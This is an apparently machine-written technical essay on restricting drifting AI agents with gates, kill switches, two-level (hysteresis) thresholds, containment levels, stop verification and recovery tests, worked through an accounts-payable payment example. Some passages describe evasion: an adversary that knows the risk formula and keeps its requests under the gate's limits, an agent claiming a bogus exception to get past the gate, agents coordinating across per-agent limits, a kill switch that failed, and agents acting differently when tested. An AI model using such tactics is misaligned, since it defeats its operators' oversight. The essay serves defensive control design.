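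Agents that only use the restricted agent's output are a harder case. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents at a financial institution and made one of them, which coordinated trades, fail its behavioural test. Their rule blocks every agent that depends on a failed one, either directly or through other agents. It blocked six, and the other ten kept working. Two of the six also used data from healthy agents, but the rule blocks an agent if even one of its sources is contaminated. The number blocked follows from the dependencies set up in the simulation, so it could be much higher or lower at another institution.

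The six included an agent that monitored position limits, one that calculated exposure to trading partners and one that sent alerts when limits were breached. A failure in the agent that coordinated trades therefore also shut down much of the monitoring of those trades. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking a risk-oversight agent could similarly disrupt supervision across an entire trading desk.

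Suppose a reconciliation agent compares the accounts-payable agent's records of the payment batch with the bank statement. Blocking the reconciliation agent would keep bad data out of its reports, but would also remove the quickest way to find out which payments went out. AWS recommends giving dependent workflows circuit breakers, which detect that an agent is unavailable and switch to a safe fallback instead of failing. The fallback here could be to reconcile from the bank's records alone.

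A sensible default is to restrict the agent and its subagents, and to warn dependent agents without stopping them. Agents that take irreversible actions based on the restricted agent's output should also stop.

### Actions already under way

The gate decides before an action runs, so it can't call back an action it has already allowed. Abak (2026) makes the same point about stop instructions in general in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an Internet-Draft (a working paper) submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A stop doesn't change what happened before it took effect, but an operation that has passed one checkpoint may still reach another.

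The gate can no longer stop the 20 payments at the bank, and recovering any of them is up to the bank. The 12 in the queue have passed the gate but not the payment software's final step, so a second stop at that step would catch them. If the restriction applies only at the gate, those 12 payments go out the next morning while everyone assumes the agent has stopped.

A call may also be in progress when the restriction starts. If the program cuts the connection while the payment software is processing a payment, the payment may still go through, but the agent's history will show no result. If the agent resumes later, it could pay the same invoice twice. It is safer to let the call finish, record the result and restrict the next call.

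The gate can allow too many calls when they arrive in parallel. Suppose the program sends payments in groups of ten, and the gate updates the score only after each group has run. After 30 payments the score is 0.063, so the gate allows payments 31 to 40, which is eight more payments, worth $32,000, than it would have allowed one at a time. To prevent this, the gate can handle calls one by one and add each approved call to the window before it considers the next.

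Marín and Chaudhary built their system, RiskGate, so that later checks can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it. Their argument for this property covers one evaluation at a time. For simultaneous evaluations, they give only an informal argument and leave a formal treatment to future work.

### Exceptions to the restriction

Wang and colleagues point out that an abrupt stop can itself cause damage. Their example is a trading agent that stops mid-task and leaves positions unhedged, meaning without the offsetting trades that limit losses. An operator can reduce such damage by exempting a few types of action from the stop.

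Reading is the easiest exception to justify. If the accounts-payable agent can still read the payment records, it can list which invoices it has paid and which remain. Kaptein and colleagues describe a risk that a harmless read is the first half of a harmful pair, but this requires the agent to send the data somewhere afterwards. Read access is therefore fairly safe if the gate blocks every route out. Those routes include web look-ups, because a web request can carry data in its address.

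Letting an agent undo its own actions can be risky, even when undoing them moves no money. An agent that has followed a fraudulent instruction could cancel the 11 genuine payments in the queue of 12 and leave the fraudulent one in place. A fixed routine outside the model could instead suspend the whole queue until someone has reviewed it.

Some tasks also need a few more steps to reach a safe state. The agent can safely stop between any two payments in the batch because each one settles a single invoice. A change of bank details might need another step if the agent enters the bank code and the account number in separate calls. Stopping between them would leave the vendor's record with a combination that matches no account or someone else's account. The operator could have the gate allow the second call, but it would be better to redesign the tool so that one call changes both.

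These exceptions work best when the operator writes them down in advance. If the agent could claim an exception by declaring that it needed another payment to reach a safe state, it could use that claim to bypass the gate.

### Graded responses

Several designs have milder steps before a full stop. In the framework by Wang and colleagues, drift counts as a risk factor rather than a violation, and the system chooses among four levels of containment according to the problem and the agent's risk tier. Applied after the 32nd payment, they would have the following effects:

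| Level | What changes | The other 32 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The system collects more data and asks a person to check high-risk decisions | Go ahead unless a check stops them |
| Planning intervention | The agent can finish its current task but can't start a new one | Go ahead |
| Tool restriction | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions | Stop |
| Isolation | Simulated tools give realistic responses with no outside effect | Appear to go ahead, but no money moves |

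Planning intervention would protect a trading agent halfway through a hedge, but it would not help with the payment batch, where the current task itself raised the score. Isolation would show what the agent does next without risking any money. However, the agent's history would then contain 32 payments that never happened, and the operator would have to correct that record before the agent returned to work.

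In Wang and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, the framework detected nearly all violations but stopped only about 58% of attempts before they completed. The two comparison systems stopped 12% and 2%.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use two grades of flag. A score between the trigger level and 1.5 times that level produces a soft flag. A person then reviews a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent and its dependents keep working. A higher score produces a hard flag, which quarantines the agent and blocks its dependents. A soft flag becomes a hard flag if nobody resolves it within 2 days for the top risk tier, 5 days for the middle tier or 14 days for the lowest.

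With the accounts-payable agent's trigger level of 0.07, the soft range would end at 0.105. The score passes 0.105 after the 41st payment, so the agent would make nine more payments, worth $36,000, than under the bare rule. A reviewer would have a chance to recognise an ordinary month-end batch while the agent made those payments. But at one payment every few seconds, they would take less than a minute, so the soft flag would help only if the agent worked slowly or the reviewer was already watching.

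In RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary's automatic controller may tighten its own limits step by step but may not loosen them. It may keep its current thresholds, lower them or activate the kill switch. Because the kill switch is always available as a last resort, the controller always has a permitted move. This does not guarantee that the kill switch works in practice.

AWS's guidance is to skip the mild steps when an anomaly is severe enough. An automated sequence saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity that carries its permissions. The role remains, so investigators can examine it. Finally, the sequence notifies dependent workflows so they can switch to their fallbacks.

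Taking the snapshot before revoking the credentials preserves evidence, but the agent keeps its permissions while the snapshot runs. An operator with a gate can prevent the agent from using them by holding all new actions first, then taking the snapshot and revoking the credentials. For the payment batch, the snapshot would also preserve the list of unpaid invoices, which a denial alone might lose.

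### The Agent Control Protocol's 500 requests

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that combines a fixed risk score for each request with signals from the agent's history, including how often the agent has repeated an action and whether it is in a cooldown. The combined score measures accumulated risk, not distance from a baseline as a drift score does. The gate approves low-risk requests with a token that is valid for one execution, escalates riskier ones for review, and denies the riskiest.

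Fernandez tested the protocol on 500 financial transfer requests. Each had a risk score of 35, low enough for approval on its own. A memoryless check with the same scoring approved all 500. The protocol approved 2, began to escalate after 3 actions and began to deny after 11.

Every request in the test was individually valid, so the result measures how strict the protocol is with repetition, not how accurately it separates harmful sequences from harmless ones. A gate that denied everything would have appeared even stricter. The accounts-payable agent's batch also consists of valid payments, and a rule this strict could interrupt it after two payments. A test of accuracy would need both harmful and legitimate sequences, with the correct decision known for each. In another experiment, Fernandez found that the protocol's original version could wrongly deny requests because of unrelated activity.

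The protocol's limits apply to each agent separately. When several agents sent the same type of request to a shared resource, each received two approvals, so the total rose in proportion to the number of agents. Fernandez presents this as a safeguard because coordinating gained the agents nothing beyond their individual allowances. But 32 agents making two payments each could complete the whole batch of 64 payments without an escalation. An operator who wants to limit the total also needs a shared count for the vendor or bank account.

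History-based limits are also vulnerable to an attacker who knows them. In a further experiment, Fernandez gave a simulated adversary the full risk formula. The adversary kept every request within policy, and the rate at which requests reached the protocol's limits fell to zero. A separate monitor of that rate detected the change three batches before it reached zero. The adversary's use of the formula supports leaving scores and thresholds out of denial messages.

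### OpenAI's monitoring of action sequences

OpenAI's post on long-horizon models describes a similar problem. In one of its examples, each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring of whole action sequences, and gave users more visibility and control.

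The company decided to pause the whole model rather than a single agent or session. That scope is much wider than the accounts-payable gate's, but it is understandable when the fault may lie in the model, since every agent running on it would share the fault. An automatic monitor of action sequences needs a narrower response for everyday use, such as holding the next action or alerting the user, because an alarm about one task is rarely a reason to stop all of them.

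OpenAI explained in August 2026 that it had narrowed another broad stop in stages. It first restored a limited and more secure way for research systems to run code, then examined each workload. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

### Checking that a stop took effect

In the 20 September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the training run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

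Abak's draft proposes a separate record for each stage between a decision and its effect. A decision to stop doesn't prove that the instruction was sent, and sending it doesn't prove that a tool received it. A tool may also receive the instruction and reject it, or report that the stop was applied while the agent carries on. Each tool that has to stop needs its own record, because one tool's response isn't evidence about another.

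Suppose the stop for the payment batch has to reach the gate, the payment software and a subagent that emails vendors to confirm payments. The records after an hour might look like this:

| Target | Receipt | Reported outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Confirmed | Applied | No new payments in the hour |
| Payment software | Confirmed | Refused, because only a manager can suspend the queue | 12 payments still due to leave |
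| Email subagent | No record | Unknown | Nobody has checked |

A dashboard that monitored only the gate would show that the agent had stopped. Under Abak's rules, however, the operator could not report that the stop had reached all its targets, because there is no record from the subagent. The instruction may have arrived and the reply been lost, but the operator still shouldn't count the missing record as a success. The payment software did receive the instruction, so its refusal needs a separate entry. Abak defines what the evidence should contain but doesn't cover how to make a tool follow an instruction.

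Operators can look for such failures before a real emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, calls for stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and has stopped acting. It argues that drills should include agents working as a team, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, although they were supposed to work separately.

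Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed procedure. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor. The employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work and whether the logs recorded what happened.

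For the accounts-payable agent, the drill could use a batch of test payments to the company's own accounts, with some queued, one in progress and one delegated to a subagent. The finance department would check the result in the payment software and on the bank statement, not in the agent's own report. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. Repeating the drill whenever the agent gets a new tool would also make sense, since each tool adds another place where the stop has to work.

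A drill covers only the routes its designers know about. Abak similarly distinguishes an operator's declaration that a list of targets is complete from evidence that it is. PocketOS might have passed a drill on its agent's official tools and still lost its database to the stray token. Operators should therefore search for such credentials before the drill.

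## Why the clearing level must lie below the trigger level

Suppose the accounts-payable agent's drift score starts just below the trigger level of 0.07 and crosses it between each of six consecutive readings, but never falls as low as 0.03. A gate that both starts and ends the restriction at 0.07 switches it on or off five times, while a gate that ends the restriction only at 0.03 switches it on once and leaves it on.

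| Reading | One level (0.07) | Two levels (0.07 and 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | Free | Free |
| 0.072 | Restricted | Restricted |
| 0.069 | Free | Restricted |
| 0.074 | Restricted | Restricted |
| 0.067 | Free | Restricted |
| 0.071 | Restricted | Restricted |

The example assumes that the score keeps moving during a restriction, for instance because the gate also scores the actions it holds. Changes this small in the score mean very little. If the agent is splitting invoices as described earlier, replacing one payment in its 100-action window with a vendor look-up lowers the score by more than 0.006, so one or two actions can cause any of the five switches.

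If the gate updates the score every ten actions, the single-level rule lets through two bursts of ten actions between holds. With the invoice-splitting mix, about eight of those 20 actions are payments, worth $32,000. The agent makes them while its behaviour is about as far from the baseline as when the gate stopped it. Each new hold can also interrupt a task partway through, such as the two-step change of bank details described earlier, and the finance department gets three alerts about one problem.

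Repeated alerts make it harder to notice the one that matters. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes an extreme case, the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the ten minutes before the explosion, and 87% of the plant's configured alarms were high priority.

### The two-level rule

A rule has hysteresis if its present state depends on its past as well as on the current reading. Let D be the drift score, T the trigger level and C the clearing level. The state S is 1 when the gate restricts the agent and 0 when it doesn't. At each reading t:

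S(t) = 1 if D(t) > T

S(t) = 0 if D(t) ≤ C

S(t) = S(t − 1) if C < D(t) ≤ T

The last line creates the hysteresis. At a score of 0.05, an agent that has never exceeded 0.07 keeps working, while one that has come down from 0.08 stays under restriction. If C equals T, the last line never applies and the rule has only one level. If the operator also requires a person to release the agent, a score of 0.03 makes the release possible but doesn't end the restriction by itself.

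The Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit that Otto Schmitt invented in 1934, follows the same rule. It turns a varying voltage into an output that is either high or low. Because the circuit feeds part of that output back to its input, once the output is high, the input has to fall well below the level that switched it on before the output goes low again. Engineers use the circuit to clean up signals from mechanical switches, whose contacts bounce when they close.

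In industrial alarms, the gap between the two levels is called a deadband. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as an arrangement in which an alarm comes on at one level and clears at another. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a chemical process, a high alarm becomes active when the measured value reaches its threshold and clears only when the value is below the threshold minus a fixed amount. For the accounts-payable agent, the deadband is 0.04.

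Engineers call repeated switching "chattering". Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers*, a supplier's guide, gives a target of zero for chattering and very brief alarms, and a limit of five before a plant should act. According to exida's *Why Should I Use an Alarm Deadband*, the alarm standard ISA-18.2 requires control systems to offer a deadband function.

An alarm in *OperAItor* only provides information, and an operator or an agent decides how to respond. A gate acts automatically, so when it chatters, it interrupts the work as well as the people supervising it.

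### The argument for a gap

The case for a lower clearing level depends on three premises:

1. The drift score varies by chance even if the agent's behaviour is constant.
2. Each switch between working and restriction has a cost.
3. A score just below the trigger level is weak evidence that the agent has recovered.

The first two premises show that the gate shouldn't respond to every small change in the score. Alone, they would support several remedies, such as smoothing the score. The third premise is the reason to set the clearing level below the trigger level.

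The size of the chance variation follows from the score's formula. A small rise in the share of one kind of action changes the score by ½ log₂(p/m) per unit of share, where p is the action's recent share and m the average of its recent and baseline shares. If the actions are independent, the score's variance between separate windows of n actions is approximately

Var(D) ≈ (1/n) Var[½ log₂(p/m)]

where the variance on the right is taken over the agent's mix of actions. For the invoice-splitting mix and a window of 100, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.022 bits. The mix in the worked score, with its many changes of bank details, gives almost the same figure.

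Suppose an agent hasn't recovered and its readings average 0.075. If they vary roughly normally around that average, about 41% of separate windows will score 0.07 or less, and about 2% will score 0.03 or less. An agent that has returned to its baseline will score 0.03 or less in more than 99% of windows. The recovered agent is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely as the drifted one to score 0.07 or less, but more than 40 times as likely to score 0.03 or less.

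It is reasonable to take an agent's past readings into account, at least until enough new behaviour outweighs them. The rule can therefore treat two agents with the same score differently, which some may object to. At 0.05, a restricted agent is not allowed to work while an unrestricted one is, even if their recent actions are identical. The restricted agent has also had a reading above 0.07, which an unchanged agent almost never produces by chance.

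A gap between the trigger and clearing levels matters much more when the gate holds or denies everything than when it only records extra detail. If the gate only did the latter above 0.07, switching on and off repeatedly would make the log untidy but do little other harm.

### Smoothing and time limits

Smoothing would stop the chattering in the six readings. With the formula from *From Admission to Invariants*, which gives the latest reading a weight of 15%, the smoothed score starts at 0.068 and never rises above 0.0695, so the gate never restricts the agent, even though its readings average slightly more than 0.07. If the behaviour continues, the smoothed score will settle close to the trigger level and start to cross it too, though less often than the raw readings do.

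Smoothing also delays the start of the restriction. When readings come from separate 100-action windows, smoothing cuts the standard deviation from 0.022 to about 0.006, but it needs five updates, or 500 actions, to move a little over halfway to a new level. Taking readings more often doesn't solve this, because readings one action apart share 99 of their 100 actions, so averaging a few of them removes little noise.

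Another remedy is to act only after the score has stayed above the trigger level for some time. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies this to systems that predict whether a business process will end badly, where the alarm fires only if the predicted probability stays above its threshold for a set number of consecutive events. If the accounts-payable gate required two consecutive readings above 0.07, none of the six readings would trigger it, because no two in a row are above that level.

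This kind of delay works well when high readings are brief and harmless. In the OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, a motor briefly draws a large current when it starts, and a delay keeps this from raising an alarm. Hospital monitors also produce many brief alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay in an intensive care unit cut false alarms by 50%, while a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In trauma resuscitation, a five-second delay cut alarm signals by 49%.

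These results don't justify a similar delay for a gate. A late alarm postpones a nurse's response, but a late restriction also gives the agent more time to act. An agent that schedules a payment every few seconds could schedule several during a 14-second delay.

Requiring readings to stay below the trigger level for a set time is a better alternative because it delays only the end of the restriction. In the example, requiring two consecutive readings at or below 0.07 produces one switch, as does a clearing level of 0.03. An article on ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, reports that a 1% deadband or a five-second delay before clearing greatly reduces chattering. A 60-second delay turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one.

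Requiring the score to stay below 0.07 for a minimum time prevents chattering as well as a lower clearing level does, but it doesn't deal with weak evidence of recovery. An agent whose score settles at 0.065 meets that requirement, however long the minimum, and returns to work with its drift uncorrected.

Requiring several readings below the trigger level also takes longer than requiring one much lower reading, for about the same assurance. The agent whose readings average 0.075 has about a 3% chance of four separate windows in a row at or below 0.07, close to its 2% chance of one window at or below 0.03. But four windows take 400 actions instead of 100. Using overlapping windows would be quicker, but the extra readings would add little evidence.

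| Method | Delays the start | Delays the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Yes | Yes | A smoothed score can still hover around 0.07 |
| Required time above 0.07 | Yes | No | The agent keeps acting during the delay |
| Required time at or below 0.07 | No | Yes | It frees an agent that settles just below 0.07 |
| Clearing level of 0.03 | No | Yes | It can keep a legitimate agent waiting |

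Adnan lists deadbands and delay timers among the techniques that can delay an alarm. In the accounts-payable gate, a deadband would do this only if the operator raised the trigger level to make room for it. If the trigger level stays at 0.07, lowering the clearing level can't delay the first crossing.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes the same asymmetry for changes to agents' policies. Restrictions apply at once, while new permissions have to wait for a minimum average time between changes. Goujon argues that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal can create other risks, such as the unhedged trades described earlier, but for payments it is usually safer to restrict quickly and clear slowly.

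The gate could also combine the two remedies. Because a single low reading can occur by chance, it could require the score to fall to 0.03 and stay at or below that level for another 50 actions.

### How wide the gap should be

A quiz question on ISA Interchange illustrates the usual method. A pressure signal has noise of just under 2%, and normal operation is 10% below the high alarm. The best deadband is 2%. With a 1% deadband, the alarm would probably chatter because the noise is larger than the deadband. With 10%, the alarm wouldn't clear until the pressure had dropped below its normal value. Even 5% is too wide, because it is more than twice the noise and covers half the distance to normal operation.

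EEMUA's alarm guidance, as reproduced by exida, gives starting deadbands of 5% for flow, 2% for level and pressure, and 1% for temperature and composition. These figures are for physical measurements and don't carry over to a drift score, but exida's advice to tune the deadband to the signal does. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011) derives the amount of chattering as a function of the alarm limit, the deadband, any time delays and the statistics of the data, so an operator who changes one of these should check the others again.

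A drift score has both fast and slow noise. The invoice-splitting agent's score typically moves by about 0.003 from one action to the next, so a gap of 0.01 between the trigger and clearing levels would prevent most of the chattering in the six readings. Over 100 actions, however, the whole window changes, and the score varies with a standard deviation of 0.022. A gap of two standard deviations would put the clearing level at 0.026, close to the finance department's level of 0.03.

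The clearing level must also be high enough for a properly working agent to reach, given the sampling noise in its score. Both limits depend on the length of the window:

| Window (actions) | Standard deviation near 0.07 | Clearing level with a gap of two standard deviations | Level that 0.5% of an unchanged agent's windows exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.008 | About 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.026 | About 0.02 |
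| 200 | 0.015 | 0.039 | About 0.01 |

With a window of 50 actions, the two requirements conflict. To allow for the noise, the clearing level would have to be 0.008 bits, below the 0.01 bits that an unchanged agent averages. The operator would have to use a longer window, raise the trigger level or accept some chattering. With 100 actions, a clearing level of 0.03 just about meets both requirements, and with 200 both are easy to meet.

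If the clearing level is far too low, an agent may never reach it. With a window of 50 actions, an unchanged agent scores below 0.002 in only about one in 11 separate windows. It can't score below 0.001, because changes of bank details make up 1% of the baseline, or half an action in 50, and a window can't contain half an action. The choice of score can also make a level unreachable. For example, the risk term in *From Admission to Invariants* would by itself have kept the simulated agent from clearing at 0.03 during accepted behaviour.

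A wide gap between the trigger and clearing levels prolongs false holds, although the window can account for more of the wait. Suppose the agent's window contains 68 ordinary actions followed by 32 payments from a month-end batch, and the agent returns to its usual mix. The payments are the newest actions, so they leave the window last. Ignoring chance variation, the score falls below 0.07 after 69 more actions, reaches 0.03 after 81 and reaches 0.01 after 90. At 30 actions a day, the gap between 0.07 and 0.03 adds less than half a day to a wait of more than two days.

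A lower clearing level causes a longer delay if the agent's work has changed for a legitimate reason. In a quarter when about a third of its actions are payments, its readings might average 0.04. Roughly one separate window in 30 would then exceed 0.07 by chance and trigger the gate. Only about 27% of later windows would be low enough to clear at 0.03, compared with about 73% at 0.05, so the average wait would be nearly four windows instead of one or two.

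Widening the gap between the trigger and clearing levels too far replaces chattering alarms with what alarm engineers call "stale" ones, which stay on for more than 24 hours. Emerson recommends action if more than five alarms are stale on any day.

Goujon approaches the gap through the time between switches. In this version of hysteresis, a controller reverses its previous decision only if doing so improves its objective by at least a fraction h. The formula, which comes from control theory, gives an average time between switches of

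τ = ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

where λ is the rate at which the controller forgets old performance and m is the number of modes it can choose from. With h at 10%, eight modes and λ at 0.0005 per second, τ is about 12 seconds. Because τ grows only with the logarithm of h, reaching five minutes with the same λ and m would take an h of about 1,000%.

Goujon's book is conceptual and reports no measurements. The formula assumes a particular type of controller, and Goujon acknowledges that nothing shows that its assumptions hold for an AI agent. It is therefore better to base the accounts-payable gap on the agent's measured scores than to derive it from the formula. Goujon's warning to calibrate hysteresis from both sides still applies, because late corrections can sustain or worsen an oscillation.

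### Transient and persistent halts

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez uses one threshold and a time window instead of separate trigger and clearing levels. A halt is transient if the drift score reaches the threshold and returns below it within the window, and persistent if the score stays at or above the threshold for the whole window. An automatic recovery process handles transient halts, while persistent ones need a signed decision from a person.

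This division between transient and persistent halts works well when the score rises once and then either falls back or stays high. If the accounts-payable agent's score jumps to 0.09, the halt is transient if the score falls to 0.02 within the window and persistent if it stays at 0.09.

The six readings are harder to classify. With a threshold of 0.07 and a window of three readings, the score never stays high long enough for a persistent halt. The readings could be interpreted as a series of transient halts, which could continue indefinitely without a person becoming involved. But Fernandez's definition says that a transient score returns below the threshold "thereafter". If that means the score has to stay there, the halts are neither transient nor persistent. Fernandez's proof that every halt is resolved assumes that each one is exactly one or the other.

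A limit on recovery attempts is a partial safeguard. If recovery fails, Fernandez reclassifies the halt as persistent. This helps if the process can detect that the agent hasn't recovered. But if a brief dip below the threshold counts as success, the cycle can start again with a new set of attempts.

Fernandez tested the system in ten simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, with a program in place of a real language model. The system halted 3,812 times, more than once for every three steps. The recovery process resolved 2,012 of these halts, and the other 1,800 needed a signed decision. Missing information can also cause a halt, so the totals don't show how many were repeated crossings of the drift threshold.

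A lower clearing level would remove the ambiguity. The six readings would then count as a single halt that began at 0.072 and hadn't ended by the last reading. With a window of three readings, the operator could class the halt as persistent, provided "persistent" meant that the restriction lasted for the whole window, not that the score stayed above 0.07.

Another solution is Adnan's generalised delay timer, which raises an alarm when a set number of the last n readings are above the limit, even if they aren't consecutive. A rule of three out of six would identify the example as a continuing problem. The timer would still need a separate rule for recovery, because a score that settled at 0.065 would soon stop meeting the alarm condition.

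### Fernandez's rule for the time window

Fernandez proposes that the window last at least three times the standard deviation of the crossing time (the number of steps the model takes to reach the threshold under growing pressure) and at most half the average crossing time.

In the six-model experiment described earlier, Gemma 4's average was 264 steps and its standard deviation 5.2. Three times 5.2 is 15.6 and half of 264 is 132, so the window should be 16 to 132 steps long. Fernandez's other runs give different ranges:

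| Model and runs | Average crossing time (steps) | Standard deviation | Permitted window (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, six-model experiment | 264 | 5.2 | 16–132 |
| Gemma 4, temperature 0.4 | 255 | 7.3 | 22–127 |
| Gemma 4, temperature 0.8 | 290 | 18.4 | 56–145 |
| Mistral, six-model experiment | 157 | 0.0 | 0–78 |
| Mistral, temperature 0.4 | 157 | 2.2 | 7–78 |

The six-model experiment also used a temperature of 0.4, so the differences between the first two Gemma 4 rows, and between the two Mistral rows, come from repeating the runs. With Mistral's lower limit of zero, a single high reading would count as persistent, which defeats the purpose of the window.

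Part of the problem is that each row summarises only three runs. If crossing times are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 5.2 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 33 steps. The lower limit for Gemma 4 could then be anywhere from 8 to 98 steps.

Variation in crossing time is the wrong measure of noise for this purpose, even if more runs would estimate it better, because it depends on how fast the score rises as well as on how much it fluctuates. Suppose the score fluctuates by 0.005. If it rises by 0.001 per step, the crossing time varies by about 5 steps, but if it rises by 0.0001 per step, the variation is about 50 steps. The rule would then require a window of at least 15 steps in the first case and 150 in the second, although the score is equally noisy in both.

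The upper limit has a different flaw. By definition, the window begins only when the score reaches the drift threshold, so the limit cannot serve the purpose Fernandez gives for it, which is to declare a halt before the model reaches that threshold. For Gemma 4, the halt would become persistent between about step 280 and step 396, depending on the window, which is after the score crosses the threshold at step 264.

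The operator needs to know how long ordinary disturbances keep the score above the trigger level. The month-end batch of 32 payments would keep the accounts-payable agent's score above 0.07 until 69 ordinary actions had followed. With a time window of 16 actions, this would be classed as persistent and sent to a person, while with a window of 80 it would be left to automatic recovery. The finance department could replay several months of accepted work, record how long each spell above 0.07 lasted, and set the window longer than most of those spells.

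## How a blocked agent can show that it has recovered

Under the two-level rule, the accounts-payable agent can return to work only after its drift score falls to 0.03. But the gate computes that score from the agent's actions, and a full hold stops those actions. Whether the score can fall depends on how the gate computes it while the agent isn't allowed to act.

### What happens to the score during a hold

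Take the agent from the worked score, which the gate stopped at 0.081 after a run of changes to bank details.

If the gate counts only actions that ran, the last 100 actions don't change during a hold, so the score stays at 0.081. The hold is permanent unless someone overrides it, and raising the clearing level wouldn't help unless it went above the trigger level.

Suppose instead that the gate takes readings at fixed intervals and treats a reading without actions as zero. Each update keeps 90% of the old score, so after n empty readings the score is 0.081 × 0.9ⁿ. The score is 0.031 after nine readings and 0.028 after ten, so the agent clears at the tenth reading just by waiting, although nothing about it has improved. The wait depends only weakly on how bad the drift was. An agent stopped at 0.5 would clear after 27 readings.

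The gate could also record each blocked attempt as a separate kind of action, "refused", which never occurs in the baseline. The score is about 0.18 once 20 refused attempts make up a fifth of the window, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when refused attempts fill the window. This happens even if the agent was only asking to read an invoice. The agent's attempts to work therefore keep the hold in place, and if it stops trying, the score doesn't change.

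The composite score in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* can have the same fault, because it rises when the agent breaks a rule. If one of ten equally weighted rules is "take no action during a hold", any attempt to act keeps the score above 0.03.

### The Agent Control Protocol's cooldown

After three denials within ten minutes, Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol blocks everything the agent requests for a fixed time, five minutes by default. Refusals during this cooldown don't add to the denial count. If they did, an agent that retried every three minutes would always have at least three denials in the previous ten minutes, and the cooldown could renew itself forever.

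Fernandez tested whether cooldowns end by using a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified version of a system can reach. The simplified version had one agent, seven time steps and a cooldown of three steps. The checker found about 3.1 million distinct states, and every cooldown due to end within the seven steps did end. This rules out some design errors within those limits, such as refusals that prolong the cooldown. It doesn't show what would happen if the clock stopped, because the clock in the model is assumed to keep advancing.

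The result doesn't extend to longer runs or to every choice of settings. With two agents, the checker reported that a time-related property had failed, but it ran out of memory before producing an example. Fernandez attributes the failure to the small log the agents shared in the model. That is plausible, but a later run with a larger log confirmed only the safety rules before it filled the disk, so the question remains open. Even a complete proof would cover only the restriction. The agent may still be just as likely to misbehave when the cooldown ends as when it began.

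The protocol also counts each denial against an agent for 24 hours. In Fernandez's simulation, a planted instruction made an agent with four tools request a series of money transfers, which triggered a cooldown. An hour after the attack, the cooldown was over, but the day's three denials still added 15 points to the risk score of every request. Requests for weather and user profiles still passed. System audits, which had gone to a person for review before the attack, rose from 60 points to 75, above the denial threshold of 70.

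This is a cautious way to return, but it could create a slower version of the loop. The agent made the same mix of ten requests before the attack and after the cooldown, and the protocol denied one before and three after. The later denials count towards the 24-hour penalty because they come from the risk score and not from a cooldown. Three a day would be enough to renew the penalty, so an agent with this daily workload might never regain its original treatment. Fernandez regards the stricter treatment of audits as intentional, and the simulation ended too soon to show whether the penalty would persist.

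### Four kinds of evidence

A gate that releases an agent on evidence needs something to observe while the agent is under restriction. There are four main options:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A temporary outside cause has probably passed | Lost work | The agent may not have changed |
| Proposed actions, scored but not run | What the agent would do now | Someone else has to do the work | An agent that gets no results behaves differently |
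| A fixed test suite | Whether known faults are gone | Building and running the tests | The agent may behave differently when tested |
| A few limited live actions | How the agent handles real work | Possible damage and close review | A small sample can miss rare faults |

Waiting makes sense when the cause of the drift is outside the agent. If the agent started paying vendors without looking them up because the vendor database was down, an hour may be enough for the database to come back. Fernandez suggests cooldowns from two minutes for internal tools to an hour for critical infrastructure. They increase with the possible damage, which has no obvious connection to how long an agent needs to recover.

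Scoring a blocked agent's proposals provides data about it again without putting money at risk. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a similar technique, called shadow running, for testing a script that may take over a routine task from an agent. Both the script and the existing process handle each task, but only the existing process's output takes effect. In the finance department, an employee could process the invoices while the agent sends its proposed actions only to the gate.

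If these proposals enter the old window and match the baseline, the score falls to 0.03 after about 50 of them, ignoring chance variation, even though half the window is still drifted behaviour. It would be better to start with an empty window and require 100 new proposals before calculating the score.

Each step of an agent's work depends on the result of the previous one, so an agent whose payment doesn't go through may propose it repeatedly, and a window full of payment proposals scores 0.69. To avoid this, the gate can return simulated results, as in the isolation level that Wang and colleagues propose, and the operator can discard the session afterwards.

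### Tests before a return to work

Narayanan and Nagaraj require a quarantined agent to pass a full set of validation tests before it returns. For agents in the top risk tier, these include extreme values for every argument of every tool call, as well as attempts to inject malicious instructions. For agents in the lowest tier, only the outputs are checked. The system logs each pass with the time, the test version and a fingerprint of the agent's instructions, so later changes to the instructions are easy to spot.

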